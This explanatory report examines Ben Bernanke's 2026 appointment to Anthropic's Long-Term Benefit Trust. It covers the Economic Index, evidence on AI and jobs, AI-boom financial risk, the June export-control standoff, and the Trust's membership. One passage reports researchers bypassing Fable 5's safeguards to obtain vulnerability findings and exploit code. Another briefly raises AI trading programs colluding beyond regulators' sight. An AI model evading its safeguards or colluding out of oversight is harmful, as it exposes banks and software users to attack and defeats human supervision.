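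In his April 2024 report, Bernanke wrote bluntly that the Bank's main forecasting model had "significant shortcomings" and that the Bank's systems were "complicated and unwieldy". Central Banking's *What is forecasting for?* describes a process that combined staff projections and the policy committee's own views into a single forecast that possibly nobody believed. The Bank of England's *Forecasting for Monetary Policy making and communication* (2024) groups Bernanke's 12 recommendations under three themes: better forecasting tools, forecasts that are more useful to the committee, and clearer explanations to the public. He wanted the Bank to make more use of alternative scenarios, which show what it would do if its central forecast turned out to be wrong. The Bank welcomed the review and committed to reform.

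Robert Wood of Pantheon Macroeconomics called Bernanke's review of the Bank of England's forecasting "a huge missed opportunity" in *The Bernanke Review*, a collection of responses edited by Aikman and Barwell. The Economics Observatory's *Why did the Bank of England need a review* argued that it left out some important issues, and suggested that the Bank had probably relied too much on the public continuing to believe that inflation would stay low. The forecasts may also have been less poor than they seemed, since *Forecasting for monetary policy* (2025) found them accurate by the usual benchmarks despite large recent errors. Much of the surge in inflation was probably unpredictable, in which case planning for several outcomes was better advice than trying to perfect one forecast.

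### What a trustee can use

The review is the closest thing in Bernanke's career to the work of a trustee. He came in from outside, questioned specialists about how they reached their conclusions and gave advice that the institution was free to ignore. But he was reviewing economists, whose models he could judge for himself, and he has no comparable expertise in AI. If Anthropic's researchers tell him that a new model is safe to release, he can ask how they tested it and what would have changed their minds, but he will need other people to judge whether the answers are technically sound.

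His experience with rare disasters is useful up to a point. He knows how a moderate loss in one place can cause failures in places that seemed unconnected to it, and he has publicly admitted choosing the wrong precedent in 2007. But Bernanke could consult records of centuries of banking panics, while a trustee worrying about an AI catastrophe has no comparable history to study. He has also been much better at responding to a crisis than at spotting one early, whereas the Trust's main power, choosing directors, works slowly and is most useful before anything has gone wrong.

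Bernanke was appointed by presidents of both parties, and he has shown that he can stick to an unpopular decision when members of both attack him. In the Brookings Institution interview, he said that once a central bank lets short-run political pressure push it into the wrong policy, its independence is "effectively gone". The pressure on a trustee would be more private, coming from executives and colleagues he knows and probably likes, and his record at the Fed doesn't show how he would handle that.

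Bernanke's habit of explaining decisions should transfer easily to the Trust, which could benefit from it, since its governing agreement was still unpublished when he joined. As a trustee, though, he has no power comparable to what he had at the Fed, where he and the other governors could approve an enormous loan to AIG within a day in September 2008.

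## Why would an AI company's oversight body want an economist?

Anthropic said it wanted Bernanke because AI may disrupt the economy and the company ought to be ready. In the announcement, Daniela Amodei said the company had "a dual responsibility to understand those effects and to act on them". Anthropic already employed economists to study the effects. Acting on them is harder, because the company causes some of them by selling its product, and it might be able to reduce them only by selling more slowly or to fewer customers. A trustee who owns no shares is better placed to recommend that than employees who report to the chief executive.

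Bernanke's own interests are known mostly from secondhand reports. According to Yicai's *前美联储主席伯南克加入Anthropic监督机构 将关注AI就业与金融风险* (2026), a Chinese news brief that credits the *Financial Times*, he said he was paying particular attention to white-collar jobs, the labor market and the financial risks of the AI investment boom. Wallstreetcn's *伯南克加入Anthropic，负责监督信托机构* differs slightly, saying he would advise Anthropic on AI's potential to replace white-collar work and on fears that heavy spending was feeding a bubble. Neither outlet quoted him directly or attributed a forecast to him. Apart from these reported remarks and his statement in the announcement, Bernanke seems to have said little in public about AI.

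### What the Economic Index measures

Anthropic's best-known economic research is the Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports on what people do with Claude. Claude does much of the measuring by answering set questions about anonymized transcripts. In January, Anthropic (2026) introduced five basic measures: how skilled the user and the AI are, how complex the task is, how much the user leaves to Claude, whether Claude succeeds, and whether the purpose is work, education or personal. Researchers also match each task with the occupation that usually performs it, so a shop owner's request for a marketing plan counts as marketing managers' work.

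For the June edition, Anthropic (2026) replaced one-week samples with continuous sampling and began to classify what each conversation produced. The most common products were explanations (17% of conversations), documents and reports (15%) and guidance (11%). People delegated far more in Claude Code, a tool built for programmers, than in ordinary chat. When the product was a blog post or article, the median chat took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session contained one human instruction.

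Anthropic also looked for signs of whether Claude assists workers or replaces them. In conversations matched with the best-paid third of occupations, Claude wrote 1.34 times as much per turn as in those matched with the worst-paid third, but people also took 1.53 times as many turns. Anthropic took this as a sign that AI was assisting people in the most valuable work. This is weak evidence about the future, because a task that takes many turns now may take only one with a better model. The blog posts suggest that changing the tool can have a similar effect.

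The June report included a survey of about 9,700 Claude users. One in ten thought they were likely or very likely to lose their job within a year, a share slightly below the normal annual rate of job loss in the United States. Respondents were more worried about other people, and over a third put a junior colleague's chance of losing their job above 60%. Most reported working faster (86%) and doing better work (69%), though people are not always good judges of their own productivity.

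The respondents were not typical workers. About 30% had computing or mathematical jobs, compared with 4% of American employees, and only 12% were women. Anthropic had also left out infrequent users. The Index is also limited because it covers only work done with Claude, so it misses the use of rival products and what happens to workers after their employers no longer need them. In mid-November, Anthropic's data page still listed 26 June as its last update, although the company's economists had published other studies since.

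Anthropic's *Scenarios for our Economic Future* lets readers try the economists' model of the US economy in 2030. The model treats each job as a bundle of tasks that AI can leave alone, assist or automate, and it allows AI to create new tasks. If AI raises growth to as much as twice the normal rate, unemployment in the model stays within its historical range. If growth is faster than any in economic history, the country becomes much richer, but pay and job prospects worsen for knowledge workers. Bernanke had urged the Bank of England to plan with scenarios like these instead of relying on one central forecast.

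### Policies for 5%, 10% and worse

Anthropic began funding outside research through its Economic Futures Program, which offered grants of $10,000 to $50,000 for studies that researchers could finish in six months. The program also held policy meetings in Washington and London in 2025. In June 2026, a month before Bernanke's appointment, Anthropic committed $200 million to a new research fund and another $150 million to fellowships for people early in their careers.

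Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* announced both sums and proposed what the US government should do at three levels of unemployment.

| Unemployment | Main proposals |
|---|---|
| About 5% | Training grants, looser occupational licensing, wage insurance, and investment accounts that can hold stakes in AI companies |
| About 10% | Larger unemployment benefits, help for the worst-hit sectors, and incentives for firms to manage job losses gradually |
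| Unprecedented | New taxes to replace lost incomes, possibly through a basic income or a public wealth fund |

Brookings called Anthropic the first leading AI developer to publish such a framework. In an essay that month, Dario Amodei suggested paying for a basic income with taxes on "relevant companies" or a higher capital gains tax, according to Fortune (2026). Either tax could cost Anthropic or its shareholders money, which makes the offer more credible. But the offer costs little for now, because the most expensive proposals apply only at unemployment rates far above today's.

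The 10% scenario contains the proposal most awkward for Anthropic. The company wrote that if AI becomes a general substitute for human labor, policymakers will need to consider the pace of its rollout. Anthropic did not say there how much revenue it would give up for a slower rollout.

### Advisers without a vote

Anthropic had many economists to consult before Bernanke's appointment. In 2025 it named ten people to an Economic Advisory Council. One member, Anton Korinek of the University of Virginia, told Hendrick (2025), in *UVA Darden Professor to Help Assess AI's Economic Impact on New Council*, that his role was to guide research and comment on Anthropic's assessments of its economic impact. Another member, Ioana Marinescu, specializes in employers' market power and was principal economist at the Justice Department's antitrust division, according to the Kleinman Center's *Ioana Marinescu*.

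Korinek later took leave from the university to join Anthropic's staff, eWeek reported in *Anthropic Launches Institute to Examine AI’s Impact on Jobs, Security, and Society*. The company also hired Zoë Hitzig, previously at OpenAI, to connect its economic research to model training.

The council's members can tell Anthropic that it is wrong, and so can staff economists if their managers tolerate it. Bernanke, acting with two other trustees, can replace a director who ignores the advice. The Trust also gives him access to company information that an outside academic would have to ask for as a favor.

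This doesn't prove that the Trust needed an economist, since the trustees could have asked the council for help. But they would then have depended on advisers the company had picked. Economics is also the one part of Anthropic's research that Bernanke can check for himself, for example by noticing when a company study rests on an unrepresentative sample.

### Fewer hires, few layoffs

In May 2025, Dario Amodei told Axios that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. Outside the pandemic, American unemployment last reached 10% in October 2009, when Bernanke chaired the Fed. It was 4.2% in June 2026, and a rise to 10% would put roughly ten million more people out of work.

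Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained*, traced how Amodei's message has shifted. In January 2026, Amodei called AI a "general labor substitute for humans". In May he sounded more hopeful, saying that if AI does 90% of a job, people can spend all their time on the other 10% and become ten times as productive. In June he warned again that lasting job losses might be intrinsic to the technology.

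The hopeful outcome, in which more productive workers keep their jobs, depends on how much more people buy. Suppose accountants become ten times as productive and tax returns become cheaper. Every accountant keeps a job if customers want ten times as many returns, but if they want only three times as many, seven in ten accountants are no longer needed for that work.

Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, publicly disagreed with the bleak version in July. He saw no significant effect of AI on the US labor market, and found that unemployment had not risen more among people whose jobs contain many tasks that Claude automates than among other workers. He did not expect AI to raise unemployment noticeably over the following year. But he found that hiring of young people had weakened in the jobs most exposed to AI. TechInformed had tentatively reported the same pattern among workers aged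 22 to 25, citing an earlier paper by McCrory and his colleague Maxim Massenkoff.

McCrory's main test is poorly suited to detecting the damage Amodei predicted. American statistics generally assign unemployed people to the occupation of their last job, so a graduate who never gets a first job as an analyst does not count as an unemployed analyst. Employers can also shrink without laying anyone off. If 100 of a company's 1,000 employees leave in a year and it hires 50 replacements, it ends the year 5% smaller.

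Later evidence suggests this is happening at some firms. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), published on 23 November, is based on interviews with people at 58 companies that use Claude. They reported few layoffs but reduced hiring. Faisal (2026), in *AI Isn't Firing People Yet*, added that many of the companies had cut contractors, especially offshore ones, who would not appear in American employment figures. The researchers chose the companies for variety, so the interviews can't be used to calculate a national hiring rate.

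Anthropic has changed its own hiring even more. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August the company's interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. Entry-level recruits fell from nearly 30% of technical hires to 9% after March 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says AI Agents Cut Its Entry-Level Hiring* (2026), which relayed a *Guardian* article. Researchers interviewed by the *Guardian* questioned the motives behind the study, since the company was about to sell shares. Their concern was reasonable, because a study showing that Claude replaces junior programmers also promotes Claude. Anthropic is also an extreme case, since few other employers have reorganized so completely around AI.

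That may explain why such large changes in individual workplaces have had little visible effect on national employment. At a conference in November, economists told the Fed's current chair, Kevin Warsh, that the pace of AI adoption depended on firms' readiness to change, and that AI use was "wide but shallow", according to Central Banking's *Firms, not tech, set pace of AI adoption, economists tell Warsh* (2026). They also raised the possibility of a "China shock" for white-collar workers, a reference to the surge of Chinese imports after 2001, which destroyed many factory jobs in particular American towns while national employment held up much better.

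Productivity figures have a similar problem. Wilmers and colleagues followed the same Anthropic employees and found that their output rose as they adopted new AI tools. But even non-technical staff would have needed half the working week to read everything their agents produced. More code or contracts per person will raise national productivity only if someone can check the work and a customer wants it.

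National data so far don't support Amodei's unemployment forecast, although its five-year period runs until May 2030. There is more evidence for his concern about entry-level jobs. As early as April, The Star's *Economists once dismissed the AI job threat, but not anymore* (2026) described a wider change of mind among economists. Anthropic's unemployment thresholds could miss a long hiring slump. The company recognized part of this problem in June, when it advised governments to watch wages and labor force participation too.

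### Could the AI boom cause a financial crisis?

AI can be useful and still be a bad investment. British railways were useful, but in the 1840s they ruined many of their shareholders. Gizmodo reported that Jason Furman, who chaired Barack Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, worries more about overvalued companies than about technology that doesn't work.

At the November conference, Warsh similarly warned that if AI investments earned less than expected, share prices could fall, the economy could slow and unemployment could rise (Rugaber, 2026, *Fed Chairman Warsh grapples with AI’s potential economic impact*). Fed staff had begun to study different scenarios. Many of Warsh's colleagues also blamed data center construction for faster inflation and were ready to raise interest rates. Higher rates would make the construction more expensive for anyone borrowing to pay for it.

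Josh Bivens of the Economic Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, estimated how a fall in share prices would affect household wealth and spending. American households own about $40 trillion of shares. If prices fell from 40 times companies' earnings to 30 times, households would lose about $10 trillion. People usually cut their spending by about two cents for each dollar of share wealth they lose, so spending would drop by about $200 billion. Relative to the size of the economy, the loss of wealth would be about half that of 2006–09. Each dollar lost would also reduce spending by less than it did then, because people cut their spending at least twice as much when their homes lose value.

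The calculation is reassuring only if the losses fall mainly on shareholders, as they did when technology shares collapsed in 2000 but not in the subprime crisis. That depends on how much of the AI boom is financed with debt and who made the loans.

Servaas Storm (2026) argued in April that AI was at the peak of a bubble, and that private credit (loans from investment funds instead of banks) was overexposed to data centers and software firms. He also expected AI's effect on productivity to be too small to justify the spending. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was three and a half times its revenue for all of 2025, which is evidence against his gloomier claims. But revenue doesn't show whether Anthropic is profitable, or whether its suppliers and their lenders will recover their money. Rijo reported from the exhibits to Anthropic's share-sale filing that Broadcom's chip notes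 amounted to $42 billion at 9% interest. Interest on that sum would be about $3.8 billion a year.

Bernanke can't do much about an industry-wide bubble from the Trust. But he could ask how Anthropic would pay for its computing power if sales fell short, which loans might come due at a bad moment, and whether a cash shortage would tempt the company to release a model early. This last question connects finance with the Trust's main purpose.

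### Banks and Mythos

Mythos, one of Anthropic's most capable lines of models, can find and exploit weaknesses in software. Such a model could help banks repair their systems or help criminals break into them. If an attack locked customers out of their accounts at one bank, depositors at other banks with the same software might reasonably start withdrawing their money, causing a bank run.

Banks can also come to depend on a model and then lose it. On 12 June the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July, according to an October Lawfare article. *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance* (Brunnermeier, 2026) cited the Mythos withdrawal as an example of dependency that could threaten the whole financial system. Brunnermeier, a Princeton economist, was addressing central bankers at the Kansas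 City Fed's annual meeting in Jackson Hole. He wanted regulators to test how firms would cope with losing their AI and to make it easier to switch suppliers.

Brunnermeier also warned of a "kill switch illusion", and the warning applies to the Trust. Suppose the Trust's directors wanted to shut down a dangerous model that hundreds of banks used to detect fraud. They would have the legal power if they won the vote, but the shutdown could cause a crisis. Shutting the model down would be much easier before the banks came to rely on it.

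He had a stranger concern about the emergency lending that Bernanke used in 2008. Trading programs that understand the financial system better than the central bank does might steer markets into situations where it has to rescue them. They might also collude in ways that no regulator could verify. The argument is theoretical, supported mostly by the sudden crashes that simpler trading programs have caused. One of his remedies is for the authorities to influence the goals AI models learn in training, which would directly involve companies like Anthropic.

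### Which decisions could Bernanke affect?

An economist on the Trust could probably do the most by pressing Anthropic to publish economic data. The company can see which tasks customers hand over to Claude months before any effect reaches official statistics, but bad news about jobs could embarrass it and its customers. The trustees can ask to see the information but cannot order the company to publish it. They can press the directors to publish it and, if their confidentiality duties allow, mention a refusal in one of their public commentaries.

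The trustees have less influence over how quickly Anthropic releases models. The 2024 safety policy that gave them a role dealt with dangerous abilities, and a model that was very good at bookkeeping would probably not have counted as dangerous, even if it put many bookkeepers out of work. Bernanke could still argue for a slower launch, but the economic case for one is often weak, because if a competitor sells a similar model the next month, Anthropic loses the revenue and the bookkeepers lose their jobs anyway. A delay makes more sense when it gives banks time to fix their software before attackers get access to the model that can break it.

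Anthropic's executives decide which public policies the company supports, and the trustees have no vote. But a tax or a rule on gradual layoffs would apply to competitors too, so it could achieve things that one company's restraint could not. Bernanke spent eight years explaining economic policy to Congress, and legislators might take him more seriously than a company lobbyist. He could also tell Anthropic in private that a proposal would not work. For example, a benefit that begins when unemployment reaches 10% would come too late for graduates who had spent years looking for a first job while the rate stayed near 4%.

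## Was the appointment also meant to reassure investors and governments?

Some observers suspected that Anthropic chose Bernanke partly because investors and officials would trust his name. The Trust could have used an economist at almost any time in 2026, but Anthropic announced his appointment 38 days after its first formal step towards selling shares and eight days after its two most advanced models returned from a government-forced shutdown.

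### The weeks before and after the announcement

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Early in the year | The Defense Department designates Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" |
| 1 June | Anthropic confidentially sends draft share-sale papers to the US securities regulator |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases the models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 12 June | The government imposes export controls, and Anthropic withdraws both models |
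| 26 June | The government lets selected US organizations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns for customers worldwide |
| 9 July | Anthropic announces that Bernanke has joined the Trust |
| 4 August | Cuéllar leaves the Trust for a job at Anthropic |
| 26 October | Anthropic files its share-sale papers publicly |

The dispute with the Pentagon began when Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Anthropic sued over the designation, and the case was still pending when Bernanke joined the trust.

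A confidential filing lets the regulator comment on a company's papers before competitors and the press can read them. When Anthropic (2026) announced its draft filing on 1 June, it said only that it now had the option to go public, depending on market conditions.

The two models released the following week were versions of the same system. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of organizations working on cyberdefense. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, 12 June, the government ordered Anthropic to cut off access for every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. The company had no quick way to check nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, accepted that the government should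 be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law, but said the order had not followed such a process.

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who bypassed Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic replied that weaker models, including some from other companies, could do the same. It still trained a new filter, which stopped the technique in over 99% of cases but also blocked harmless requests more often. It promised officials earlier access to powerful new models and staff to help test them.

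Bove (2026) described a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (*Fortune*, 1 July). Bove added that open hostility with the Trump administration could hinder the share sale, as could the risk that officials would shut the models down again. Anthropic's trouble with the government was therefore also a problem for potential investors.

### How observers read the choice

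Much of the coverage kept to the facts in the press release. Reuters reported the appointment without suggesting a motive. PYMNTS's *Former Fed Chief Ben Bernanke Joins Anthropic’s Watchdog Group* was similar but mentioned that Anthropic had also launched a website that day for hard questions about AI's impact on jobs, society and families. Both announcements may have been part of one effort to win public trust, though companies often publish unrelated news on the same day.

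The Next Web called the appointment "both substance and signal". It noted that financial regulators were worried about what Mythos could do to banks, so recruiting someone who had managed a financial crisis looked like a bid for credibility. It saw the same pattern in Anthropic's repeated meetings with senior officials and its call at the G7 for a US-led AI coalition.

It also reported an argument from the Trust's supporters that having someone as well known as Bernanke makes the trustees riskier to ignore. If a little-known trustee resigned because Anthropic had dismissed a warning, the news might last a day, but if Bernanke did, shareholders and newspapers around the world would ask what he had seen. Anthropic's executives know this, so they may listen to him more carefully in private even if he never threatens to leave. The appointment would then reassure outsiders partly because his resignation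 could hurt Anthropic.

The Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn tied the appointment more closely to the share sale. It argued that the quality of Anthropic's governance would directly affect the sale, and that choosing Bernanke was "perhaps" a strategic way to signal sound governance beforehand. It also cited unnamed outsiders who saw the appointment as an attempt to make the company's public mission more believable. Neither outlet cited anyone involved in the choice as saying it was meant to reassure, so these are commentators' guesses, though sensible ones.

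Some social media users complained of a revolving door between government and technology, but the complaint fits Bernanke poorly. The phrase usually describes officials who go to work for companies they used to regulate, or who sell their contacts. Bernanke had left the Fed more than twelve years earlier, the Fed had not regulated Anthropic, and he was joining a body meant to supervise the company. The complaint was still predictable, because his fee from Anthropic was unpublished and the company had a lot of business before the government.

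In July, economists and governance scholars seem to have said little about the motive. People interested in AI safety later commented mostly on the mix of trustees. Kingston, a business ethics professor who posted after Cuéllar left, thought the Trust now represented concerns about economic disruption well and concerns about losing control of AI less well.

### Whom could Bernanke reassure?

Investors had specific questions about Anthropic's governance that only legal documents, not a famous trustee, could answer. PitchBook's *The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026), an analysis for investors written before the public filing, gave the company 8.0 for governance but projected a range of 5.5 to 8.5 once the filing appeared, the widest range on its scorecard. The analysts did not know whether Dario and Daniela Amodei would get founders' control through a special class of shares, or whether the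 Trust would keep its status.

A strong trustee can both reassure and worry shareholders. Anthropic's registration statement has a section on the risks of its governance structure, and one obvious risk is that people with no money in the company might put its mission ahead of profit. A buyer of shares might therefore prefer a weak Trust. Bernanke could offer such a buyer predictability. He spent eight years running an institution whose hints could move markets, and few people would expect him to dismiss a board on impulse. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic was trying in the filing to claim a grand mission while sounding as much like a normal company as possible. A former Fed chair suits both aims better than a researcher known mainly for predicting human extinction would.

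If Anthropic meant the appointment to reassure investors and governments, it made little use of it in the filing's opening pages, which describe trustees with expertise in "AI safety, national security, public policy, and social enterprise". The list omits economics, though public policy could cover Bernanke. The wording may predate his appointment, but the omission would be odd if Anthropic had recruited him mainly to impress the people reading those pages.

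Whether the appointment could reassure governments depends on which officials are meant. The Pentagon wanted fewer restrictions on military use, and Bernanke, an expert on banking panics, had nothing obvious to offer it. The dispute continued after he joined, and in September a federal appeals court upheld the designation two to one, The Next Web reported in October. The Commerce Department's objection in June concerned a way around Fable's safeguards. By the time Anthropic announced Bernanke's appointment, it had answered that objection with the new filter and promises of more testing, and the controls had ended.

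Financial regulators are a more plausible audience, because they were the officials worried about how Mythos might affect banks, and they know Bernanke's work. Anthropic also said it had been discussing AI security that spring with government departments including the Treasury. A central banker who hears that Bernanke can question the company's leaders might be somewhat less worried, or would at least have someone to contact.

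In August, Anthropic hired Cuéllar, who had been a trustee for seven months, to lead its policy work and its relationships with governments worldwide. Dastin's Reuters article *Anthropic names global affairs chief to tackle AI policy* reported that his job included finding common ground with the Trump administration. Anthropic never described Bernanke's role in such terms. Still, Cuéllar's move shows that the company and the trustees were looking for people with similar backgrounds, which makes it harder to believe that nobody considered how officials would see Bernanke.

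### Does the timing fit?

The appointment came between the confidential and public filings, which is consistent with Anthropic wanting to look well governed before selling shares. But the timing is limited evidence of that motive, because almost any date in 2026 would have been close to some step in the sale or some dispute with Washington.

The trustees had also probably been looking for some time. When Bernanke joined, only three of the five seats were filled. In January, when it announced Cuéllar's appointment, Anthropic (2026) had published a farewell from Zachary Robinson, one of the original trustees. After Cuéllar left on 4 August, about 11 weeks passed before *Fortune* reported on 21 October that Stubbs had joined. If finding Bernanke took at least that long, the search began by April. If it took a year, as the search for the first trustees had, it began in the summer of 2025.

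Both estimates are rough. The trustees already had another empty seat in August, so they may have been talking to Stubbs before Cuéllar left, and they could have asked Bernanke without much of a search. But the announcement came only 27 days after the export controls, which is not long to approach a former Fed chair, check for conflicts of interest and agree terms. The standoff in June probably did not prompt the search, though it could have made everyone more eager to finish it.

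An early start is weaker evidence against the investor explanation. A draft like the one Anthropic sent in June takes months to prepare, so by April the company's executives were presumably planning for a sale, and the trustees may well have known.

### Who was signaling?

The trustees chose Bernanke, so he was not simply a celebrity picked by Anthropic's executives or bankers. But the trustees had to consult the company, which gave it a chance to influence them. Anthropic's lawyers wrote on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance that the Trust's design combined some independence for the trustees with "a close working relationship" between them and the company. An executive could have suggested Bernanke during the consultation, and the trustees could have agreed for reasons of their own.

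The other trustees had a good reason to want a famous colleague. Critics doubted that the Trust mattered, and a trustee whose resignation would make headlines gives the others more influence. A company that wanted the Trust to have no real power would do better to choose someone agreeable and little known.

They had also favored former officials before the share sale. When Anthropic introduced Fontaine, it listed his work at the National Security Council and the State Department, in Congress, and on the Defense Policy Board. Cuéllar had worked in three presidential administrations. Bernanke was the third recruit in a row with long government experience, which suggests a settled preference more than a hurried response to the events of June. That preference could itself come from a wish to be taken seriously in Washington.

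The choice of Bernanke over other economists is better evidence of signaling than the date of his appointment. Daniela Amodei spoke of AI's effects on workforces, but Bernanke made his name studying banks. If the trustees had cared only about jobs, they could have looked for a labor economist or one of the several academics who had spent years studying AI. Most of them would have been little known to pension fund managers or senators. The best counterargument is that a trustee needs more than knowledge of the subject. Bernanke had run a large institution in an emergency and made unpopular decisions under political attack, and few lesser-known economists have done the same.

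Bernanke had reasons of his own to accept. In June 2025, nearly a year before the confidential filing, he endorsed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book arguing that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone. He called it a "clearly written and compelling account" of the risks, according to *New Endorsements for “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where the book's two authors work. He also signed a statement by more than 200 economists and AI researchers that AI could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and far faster. Guggenheim, in *AI & Tech Brief*, noted that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark signed it too. Endorsing the book doesn't mean Bernanke accepts its conclusion, but someone choosing a trustee only to reassure investors would probably have hesitated to pick a person who had publicly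 praised it.

### How to tell expertise from reassurance

The two motives are hard to separate because the qualities that would make Bernanke a good trustee would also reassure investors and governments. Outsiders have good reason to trust Anthropic more when a capable trustee joins, even if the company also uses the appointment for publicity. That reassurance would be unwarranted if Anthropic kept him from doing a trustee's work.

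Bernanke's acceptance also gave outsiders a little information about the Trust. He had a reputation to lose, and he could presumably ask to read the Trust Agreement, which the public could not see in July, and decline if he found the arrangement worthless. But eminent people sometimes misjudge companies. Two former US secretaries of state, George Shultz and Henry Kissinger, sat on the board of the blood-testing company Theranos while it was deceiving its investors.

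Records of the search would be the most direct evidence of motive. A 2025 list that included capable but little-known economists would suggest that the trustees wanted expertise first, while a list of household names, drawn up with advice from the banks selling the shares, would suggest that they put reassurance first. It would also help to know who first proposed Bernanke and whether the trustees had rejected anyone the company preferred. The trustees could explain their motives themselves, but people tend to remember their own motives favorably. Shah's praise in the press release is consistent with either motive.

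The trustees' next choice counts slightly against the idea that Bernanke's appointment was also meant to reassure investors. Stubbs is an astrophysicist, not an obvious person to recruit to reassure fund managers, and the appointment became public five days before Anthropic's public filing. This is weak evidence because Bernanke was already a trustee by then.

Bernanke's own conduct after the share sale will be more informative. If the company needed him mainly for the sale, he will probably do little afterward beyond giving a few speeches and appearing on its website. If the trustees wanted his judgment, he should be asking for internal data and commenting on the company's economic studies, including some whose results Anthropic would rather not publicize. Much of that work would be private, so a quiet year would not prove that his appointment was for show. A published study that credits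 him with changing its conclusions would be much harder to explain as public relations.

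## Who sits on the Trust, and is expertise in AI safety missing?

Nine people had served on the Trust by the end of October 2026. Only one of them, Paul Christiano, had made a career of technical AI safety research, and he left in April 2024.

| Trustee | Position on joining | Joined | Left | Stated reason for leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neil Buddy Shah (chair) | Head of the Clinton Health Access Initiative | 2023 | | |
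| Kanika Bahl | Head of the development charity Evidence Action | 2023 | January 2026 | End of term |
| Zachary Robinson | Interim head of the charity Effective Ventures US | 2023 | January 2026 | End of term |
| Jason Matheny | Head of the research organization RAND | 2023 | December 2023 | To avoid possible conflicts with RAND's policy work |
| Paul Christiano | Founder of the Alignment Research Center | 2023 | April 2024 | To lead AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute |
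| Richard Fontaine | Head of the Center for a New American Security | 2025 | | |
| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | President of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace | January 2026 | August 2026 | To take a job at Anthropic |
| Ben Bernanke | Fellow at the Brookings Institution | July 2026 | | |
| Christopher Stubbs | Physics and astronomy professor at Harvard | October 2026 | | |

Anthropic explained the first two departures in a note that a reader copied into the discussion below *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*. It added that the trustees would elect replacements "in due course". The first replacement, Fontaine, joined in 2025. In January 2026 Anthropic announced that Cuéllar was joining and that Bahl and Robinson were leaving, which reduced the Trust from four members to three. The company said that the two had concluded their terms, but not whether they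 had wanted another.

The Trust has therefore had fewer than five members for nearly all of the time since Matheny left. Kreps, Liddell and Narasimhan all joined Anthropic's board while the Trust had only three members. Kingston wondered whether a supermajority of investors had reduced the Trust's size, but Kahn counted two open seats before Stubbs took one, so all five seats still existed.

### Cuéllar's move to the company

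Anthropic named Cuéllar as a trustee when it announced Bernanke's appointment on 9 July, but he was not on Kahn's list in October. He had given up the seat by 4 August, when Anthropic, the company he had been supervising, made him its first chief global affairs officer. Dastin reported that Cuéllar would answer to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. In January the plan had been for him to return to Stanford and lead two of its academic programs.

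Anthropic did not say when its talks with Cuéllar began. The date matters because he was one of the three trustees who chose Bernanke less than four weeks earlier, and a trustee who is discussing a job with a company's executives is hardly independent of them. The ban on owning shares doesn't solve this problem, because trustees can still hope to earn money from the company later. Some who see a colleague move straight into a senior post may hesitate to annoy the executives who would hire them.

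Nothing public suggests that Cuéllar was lenient with Anthropic, and someone with his career probably had other offers. A job at the company is also unlikely to tempt Bernanke, who is 72. But a waiting period of a year or two, like those many governments impose on departing officials, would protect the Trust from the suspicion that trustees are lenient in the hope of being hired.

The move also left the Trust without its most experienced member on AI policy. Cuéllar had co-led California's working group on the most capable AI models and had begun organizing classes on AI at Stanford almost a decade earlier.

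### Stubbs

Stubbs became known in cosmology as a member of a team that found that the expansion of the universe is accelerating. He was the first project scientist of what is now the Rubin Observatory in Chile, and was Harvard's dean of science from 2018 to 2024. He also belongs to JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government on defense and technology. According to Kahn, Stubbs has recently written about how to keep research reproducible when an AI model can give different answers to the same question.

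Until the start of October, Stubbs was also the senior adviser on generative AI to Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences. The Harvard Crimson's *Former Harvard AI Adviser Joins Anthropic Oversight Trust Weeks After Stepping Down* (2026) reported that he helped get the faculty's members access to leading AI models, including Claude. His successor had spent the previous year on leave working with Anthropic. These connections suggest that Stubbs and Anthropic already knew each other, though none of them gave him a financial stake in the company.

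When the student newspaper asked Stubbs for comment, he referred its reporters to Anthropic. This looks a little odd because he will be overseeing the company, though many new appointees let a press office handle press questions.

### How trustees choose trustees

Anthropic's lawyers, writing for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, compared the Trust to the board of a hospital, whose directors also appoint their successors.

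Little is known about how the trustees consult the company before they vote on a candidate. The best evidence comes from Fontaine, who said when Anthropic announced his appointment that conversations with "Dario, Daniela, and the LTBT team" had persuaded him that the company took AI's dangers seriously. So he had spoken to the company's two most senior executives, as well as the Trust, before he joined. Any sensible candidate would want such a meeting, but it also lets the executives form an opinion of the candidate and pass it on to the trustees. No disagreement over a candidate has become public, which could mean that the trustees choose people everyone likes, or that they drop anyone the executives dislike.

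The main argument for letting trustees choose their successors is that the alternatives have drawbacks. If shareholders chose them, the Trust would answer to the investors it is meant to counterbalance. If executives did, they would be choosing their own supervisors. Government appointments would have let the Trump administration, which was in open conflict with Anthropic for much of 2026, pick the people who elect most of Anthropic's board. Self-selection also helps a group keep its purpose, because people who care about the mission tend to choose others who do.

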